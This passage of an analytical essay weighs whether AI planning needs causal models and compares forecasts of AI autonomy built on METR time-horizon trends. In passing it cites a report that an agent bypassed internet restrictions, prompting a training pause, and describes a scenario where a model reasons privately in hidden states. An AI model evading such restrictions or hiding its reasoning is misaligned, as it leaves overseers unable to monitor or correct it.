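### Does planning require a model of cause and effect?

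Correlations can be enough to make a prediction, but a planner has to anticipate what will happen if it changes something. The Financial Times' *AI world models need to understand cause and effect* argues that current AI models capture correlations, while planning involves "what if" questions about events that have not happened yet.

Suppose an ice cream shop charges $4 on 80% of hot days and on 20% of cold days, and $3 the rest of the time. Half of all days are hot.

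| | Average sales at $3 | Average sales at $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hot days | 120 | 100 |
| Cold days | 60 | 40 |
| All days in the records | 72 | 88 |
| All days if the shop fixed its price | 90 | 70 |

The records make the higher price look better, because the shop mostly charges it in good weather. Raising the price actually loses 20 sales on any given day. A causal model corrects for this by averaging over the weather as it really occurs:

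$$E[\text{sales} \mid do(\text{price})] = \sum_{w} P(w)\, E[\text{sales} \mid \text{price}, w]$$

In this notation, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" means setting the price instead of observing it, and $w$ is the weather.

An agent that confused the two would make bad plans, and it could confuse them even if it predicted well. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* cites an analysis of OthelloGPT, a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The model predicted moves well but had learned some rules that don't always hold. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, wants AI systems to keep explicit records of objects, their properties and the relations between them, and to update these records as events unfold.

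But none of this shows that the causal model has to be a separate component of the network. A language model could write the formula above as a short program. If the shop had never recorded the weather, a causal architecture would lack that information too, but either kind of agent could still learn the effect of price by setting it at random for a few weeks.

GPT-6 Astra did something similar in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. It acted, observed the results and wrote down rules about what caused what. One of its notes read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records an object and its properties much as Marcus proposes. In the maze game where it wrote its own planning programs, it also wrote a program to check its predictions against what it saw. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed, so it wasn't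 relying on extensive trial and error.

These results are strong evidence that a language model can build and use an explicit model of an unfamiliar environment. They are weaker evidence about ordinary work. ARC Prize stresses that the games are deterministic, so each action reveals a rule that will still hold later. A shop's customers, by contrast, change their minds, and the causes of a bad month may never appear in the data. A maze is also easier to describe in code than the way a wet towel folds, which is the sort of problem JEPA's abstract summaries are meant to handle.

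### When the transformer absorbs a new idea

Successful proposals may end up as modified transformers, and some are already close to that. Among released models, hybrids come closest to a new architecture. Largely to save memory, their developers added a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that a pure transformer lacks. If that counts as a major change, they have already made one. But hybrids keep this summary only while they process a text, and their weights stay frozen afterwards.

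It is hard to tell from the design alone whether Hope counts as a new architecture. A conventional transformer is the special case of Hope's memory system with one feedforward block that never updates. Behrouz and colleagues also describe how to start from a pretrained transformer and let its blocks update during use. With a learning rate of zero, the model stays the same, and with a slightly higher rate, it learns during use. An engineer could reasonably call this a new setting, although it changes what the model can retain. Google's sleep method similarly adds experts to a mixture-of-experts layout, which many leading models already have.

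If an agent built this way ran a shop for a year, people who expected transformers to suffice could say that it was still a transformer, while those who expected a new architecture could say that it worked only because its weights kept changing. World models could cause the same disagreement. A network that simulates customers is a major change to the agent's architecture if the agent consults it before every decision, but no change if a developer uses it only to generate practice for an ordinary language model.

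An agent's memory is a clearer test of its design than the name engineers give that design. If someone deleted the agent's notes and conversation history after six months of work, it would still know much of the job if it had learned in its weights, but with fixed weights it would have to learn the job again from the beginning.

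## What do forecasts of AI autonomy assume about training and architecture?

Most forecasts of AI autonomy extend a past trend, which assumes that developers will keep inventing new methods about as fast as they have so far. Such a forecast can come true whether or not present methods are enough, because the trend measures only results, not which inventions produced them. Forecasters who predict later dates usually doubt that the trend applies to the work they care about, or that developers will keep inventing new methods.

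### What a trend line takes for granted

METR's time horizon has risen since 2019 as developers introduced chat training, then reasoning models, then RL with tools, while enlarging the models and improving the harnesses. The trend measures how fast the horizon grows while developers keep making changes of that size. To forecast what a fixed recipe can do, someone would have to measure its returns to more compute, as Khatri and colleagues did for RL on short problems. Their curves level off, but METR's trend has not, possibly because developers replaced each recipe before its gains stopped growing.

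In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi and Abram Demski debate this assumption. Both worry about the risks of advanced AI, but Demski expects it much sooner. He counts two major changes of direction in about four years, chat training with human feedback in late 2022 and reasoning models in September 2024, and sees no reason for such changes to stop. Tsvi replies that a powerful general mind probably needs several more algorithmic ideas, and that most researchers never have even one such idea. They could both accept all the data in METR's graph and still make different predictions about the next point.

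A trend line can also stay smooth when the underlying technology changes. Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, argues that language models will not become broadly capable agents. One reply to the post describes a contest to train a small language model quickly, in which 21 separate innovations cut the training time 15-fold. Ruthenis answers that new technologies often come from a different line of work; cars, for example, did not come from breeding horses. But early cars were only a little better than horses, so a graph of travel speeds might have shown no jump when people switched. If agents reach month-long tasks on schedule, METR's graph won't show whether they did so with an ordinary transformer.

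### From twelve hours to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. The number of doublings from there to a month is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{12} \approx 3.8$$

At four months each, they take about 15 months and end around May 2027. At seven months each, they take nearly 27 months and end in spring 2028. Other starting points give other dates:

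| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 3.8 | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 5.3 hours at 50% (low end of METR's interval) | 5.0 | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| About 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| A little over 1 hour at 80%, February 2026 | About 7 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |

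The 40-hour figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand. At four months per doubling, it gives the same date as the February figure does, so the faster rate held at least until September. Even at that rate, requiring 80% reliability delays the date by more than a year. An agent that finishes a month's work only half the time would still need someone to check it every time.

The forecast would clearly have failed if the best model METR had tested by May 2027 still had a horizon below 80 hours. Even the slower rate, one doubling every seven months, would take the horizon from 40 hours to about 88 by then. The forecast could also hold on METR's tasks but fail elsewhere, if models reached 167 hours only on tasks that a program can score.

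*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of computing. It estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. If a company's total computing quadruples in a year while RL's share rises from 1% to 10%, RL computing grows 40-fold. Once RL uses half of the total, its share can at most double, so RL computing soon grows no faster than the total. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's new suite equals tenfold growth a year, so this slowdown hadn't appeared by autumn 2026. Demski expects a later slowdown because spending on computing cannot keep growing exponentially much beyond 2030. His odds for each single year therefore fall after 2030.

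These dates also depend on companies continuing to train and release models. In September 2026, Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that the company had dropped a planned October release. If every leading developer stopped for six months, these dates would slip by about six months. If only one stopped, a competitor might take the lead with little delay. A period without visible progress could therefore reflect caution rather than a technical limit.

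### What named forecasters add to the trend

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their reasons include METR's enlarged task suite and results for newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6. These reasons concern how fast the trend is moving, not which methods will continue it. The milestone also doesn't require full autonomy, since a company could prefer AI to its engineers while its researchers still supervised every project.

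*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is more specific about methods. In early 2027, its fictional company lets its model pass rich internal states back to itself instead of only text, which gives the model a better memory and a private way to reason. The company also adopts iterated distillation and amplification, a form of self-training. The model uses a lot of computation to get a better result on a task than it could produce quickly, trains to produce such results quickly, and then repeats the process. AlphaZero's search and network improved each other in the same way.

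One of the best-known forecasts of rapid progress includes a major architectural change and a close relative of self-play. A scenario has to choose some path, and the forecast allows for substitutes with a similar effect, so it doesn't imply that progress is impossible without these two changes. Since it was published, the length of tasks AI systems can complete has kept growing, without public evidence that leading models reason in hidden states.

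*On economics of ASI agents* forecasts that AI agents will have even odds of completing a month-long plan by about January 2029. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, that implies a doubling every nine months if a month means 167 working hours, or every six if it means 720 clock hours. The post focuses on the cost of failed attempts. With a 12-hour horizon, an agent would need an average of about 15,000 attempts to complete one 167-hour task under Ord's constant hazard, but about 29 under Hamilton's falling hazard with $\kappa = 0.6$. Someone must also identify the successful attempt, and the post argues that human checking costs more than computing on complex tasks. The forecast assumes that continual learning remains unsolved, and the post warns that solving it would shorten the timetable sharply, while a collapse in AI investment would push the date back.

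The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for a much more demanding milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) in 2047. The forecasts don't assume any particular method, and panellists could allow for a deliberate slowdown. These dates are hard to compare with a date for month-long software tasks, because falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay AGI.

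Karpathy's "decade of agents" is also an extrapolation, but it extrapolates the rate of invention. According to Zvi's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy expects algorithms to keep changing about as fast as before and thinks that data, hardware and software all have to improve together. He admits that the ten-year figure comes mostly from intuition built up over 15 years in the field. He is forecasting an agent that could work as an employee, which is much further off than one that can do a month of checkable programming.

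Zvi objects that progress is speeding up, and that developers can make up for one weak factor by adding more of the others. He suggests imagining a system that kept GPT-3's architecture but used modern techniques and budgets for everything else. If it came close to today's agents, architectural progress would have mattered little so far. The open recipes suggest that this is the case, since they combine slightly modified transformers with much better training. But they can't show whether the same approach will give an agent the memory it needs for a year-long job.

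### When AI speeds up AI research

Agents that do AI research could speed up the development of better agents, which could then do more of the research. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which bases its forecast on METR's trend, calls this recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in its model. Nobody knows how much progress a given mix of AI talent and computing power would produce.

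A simple formula shows where the uncertainty matters. Suppose the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

$$T = d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

With $d = 4$ and $r = 0.9$, the 3.8 doublings to a working month take 13 months instead of 15, and the 7.4 doublings to a 2,000-hour working year take 22 months instead of 30. A feedback loop of this strength has little effect on when systems reach a month-long horizon, but a much larger effect on when they reach longer ones. The formula has to break down at some point, because it implies infinitely many doublings within 40 months.

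In 2025, Greenblatt expected that AI research might start speeding up substantially when horizons reached about a month, where the extrapolation above ends. He gave about a 15% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, down from 25% at the beginning of 2025. He also warned against extrapolating four years ahead, because growth in computing would probably be slowing by then, while the horizon could plausibly grow faster than exponentially.

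Some of the speed-up may have started already, since METR thinks AI is behind most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The recent trend already partly reflects faster research, so someone who starts from a four-month doubling time and halves it to allow for AI assistance may be counting the same effect twice.

Demski and Tsvi disagree about what faster research would achieve. Demski argues that researchers on AI capabilities can keep fixing weaknesses as they appear, with as many attempts as they need, and that they would have more time to think about new approaches if assistants did the routine work. Tsvi doubts that this would more than double the pace of the research that matters, because people don't have deep ideas ten times as often when they have ten times as much free time. Tsvi also argues that working through ideas three times as fast is of little use if companies are pursuing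 the wrong ones.

### How the predictions of 2025 have held up

Ruthenis predicted in early 2025 that agents would keep losing their way on long tasks. He argued that a model works from patterns memorized in training and goes wrong when a task becomes too complicated for them. More training, he thought, would add patterns and make the model useful for slightly more tasks. He expected the evidence to almost rule out the competing views by the end of 2025.

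This forecast was wrong for software. The leading model's time horizon rose from one hour to more than five during 2025, then to twelve in early 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations of agents completing very large software tasks with only a moderately sophisticated harness. The models of late 2025 had already exceeded its author's expectations, and the next generation did so again.

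Those tasks were easy to check, however, and Ruthenis had also predicted that RL would not generalize meaningfully beyond such work. That forecast has been more accurate. The shop-running agent Luna and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested all struggled with work that was slow or hard to check. But he went too far in predicting that models would "reliably fall flat on their faces" outside the tasks they had trained on. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games and usually needed fewer actions than people did, at least in the harness that preserved its reasoning.

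Ruthenis did not expect AI to solve mathematics, but wrote that if it did, his other predictions might no longer hold. He also thought models would probably master FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026. Saturating a benchmark is far from solving mathematics, but his caveat now looks more relevant than he expected.

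His main forecast is that present methods will not produce broadly capable agents by the 2030s. This can't be checked yet, and it will be hard to check even then, because he allowed that the new approach might be "a slight tweak" to the existing architecture. One reader complained that the evidence he would accept against his view amounted to AGI.

The main forecasts in the 2025 dialogue also remain unresolved. Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. Tsvi argued against that estimate and gave a less than 4% chance that the leading companies' current work would produce AGI by then. The discussion that followed included claims that are easier to test. Sceptics pointed to agents that struggled with Pokémon and made terrible decisions when running a vending-machine business. Others replied that developers had not yet trained models for such tasks, and that the results of such training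 would be the real test.

One participant said that if models were still worse than children at such games at the end of 2025, that would be a significant reason to expect slower progress. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5% on games that people can solve. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% even in the less favourable harness. Anyone who had lengthened their forecast that spring because of game scores would soon have had to reverse the change.

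A sceptic in the same discussion promised to reconsider if horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. METR's measurement reached that range in February 2026, but OpenAI's research tasks imply a horizon of only a little over two hours, so whether the condition has been met depends on which tasks count as realistic. The objection about vending has held up better. Even in a simulated business, Vending-Bench 2, the leading models still earn a small fraction of what a good human strategy would. Developers have probably trained agency directly, and the gains have been largest in games and software. This comparison is imperfect because the companies don't say which tasks they trained on.

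Some forecasters who followed the trend were too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the length of the leading software horizon at the end of the year, and within weeks she thought her forecast was much too conservative. She reviewed her other forecasts five months early in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had doubted that AI could get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, she at first considered that forecast refuted, then decided the evidence was more ambiguous. A trend helped her less with this forecast, because journals judge whether a result is worth proving as well as whether the proof is correct.

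### Which disagreement moves the date most?

Two numbers capture much of the disagreement. Let $p$ be the chance that present methods are enough for a stated level of autonomy. If they aren't, let $h$ be the chance in each year that researchers find the missing component, whether that is self-play, learning in the weights or something nobody has proposed. After $n$ years of searching, the chance that neither has worked out is

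$$(1-p)(1-h)^n$$

In this example, the level is a month of ordinary work at 80% reliability. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates. We assume that present methods, if sufficient, reach this level at the start of 2029, which is between the two dates for 80% reliability in the earlier table. If a component is missing, we assume that the search for it starts in January 2027 and that developers need another year after finding it to build it into agents. The table gives the median date for reaching the level, and then the chance that no agent has reached it by the start of 2031.

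| Chance that present methods suffice | Missing component: 20% chance a year | Missing component: 5% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Start of 2029 (20%) | Start of 2029 (34%) |
| 30% | Mid-2029 (36%) | Mid-2034 (60%) |
| 10% | Mid-2030 (46%) | Mid-2039 (77%) |

If $p = 30\%$ and $h = 5\%$, for example, there is a 30% chance that present methods suffice, a 10% chance that a missing component arrives in time, and a 60% chance that neither happens by 2031.

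The pace of invention has no effect on the median for someone who thinks present methods will probably suffice, but it matters more than anything else in the table for someone who doubts that they will. Lowering $p$ from 30% to 10% delays the median by only about a year if new components come quickly, while lowering $h$ from 20% to 5% delays it by five to nine years. Doubts about present methods cause long delays mainly when new components are also expected to come slowly. With $h$ at 5%, lowering $p$ from 60% to 30% adds more than five years.

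The forecasters' arguments suggest very different values of $h$. Demski counts two changes of direction in four years. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any year is about 39%, though the next one might not be the one that is missing. Ruthenis guessed the remaining insights would take 5 to 15 years, and a median wait of ten years corresponds to about 7% a year. Tsvi thinks the required ideas are much rarer than changes like reasoning models, which would make Demski's count the wrong guide.

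AI assistance also matters most for doubters. If it doubled $h$ from 5% to 10%, the median for someone with $p$ at 30% would move from mid-2034 to early 2031. Tsvi would object that assistants can speed up experiments without making the missing idea more likely. The measured speed-up at Anthropic doesn't resolve this, because it reflects how fast the company is improving with its current approach, not whether it is closer to finding an idea that approach lacks.
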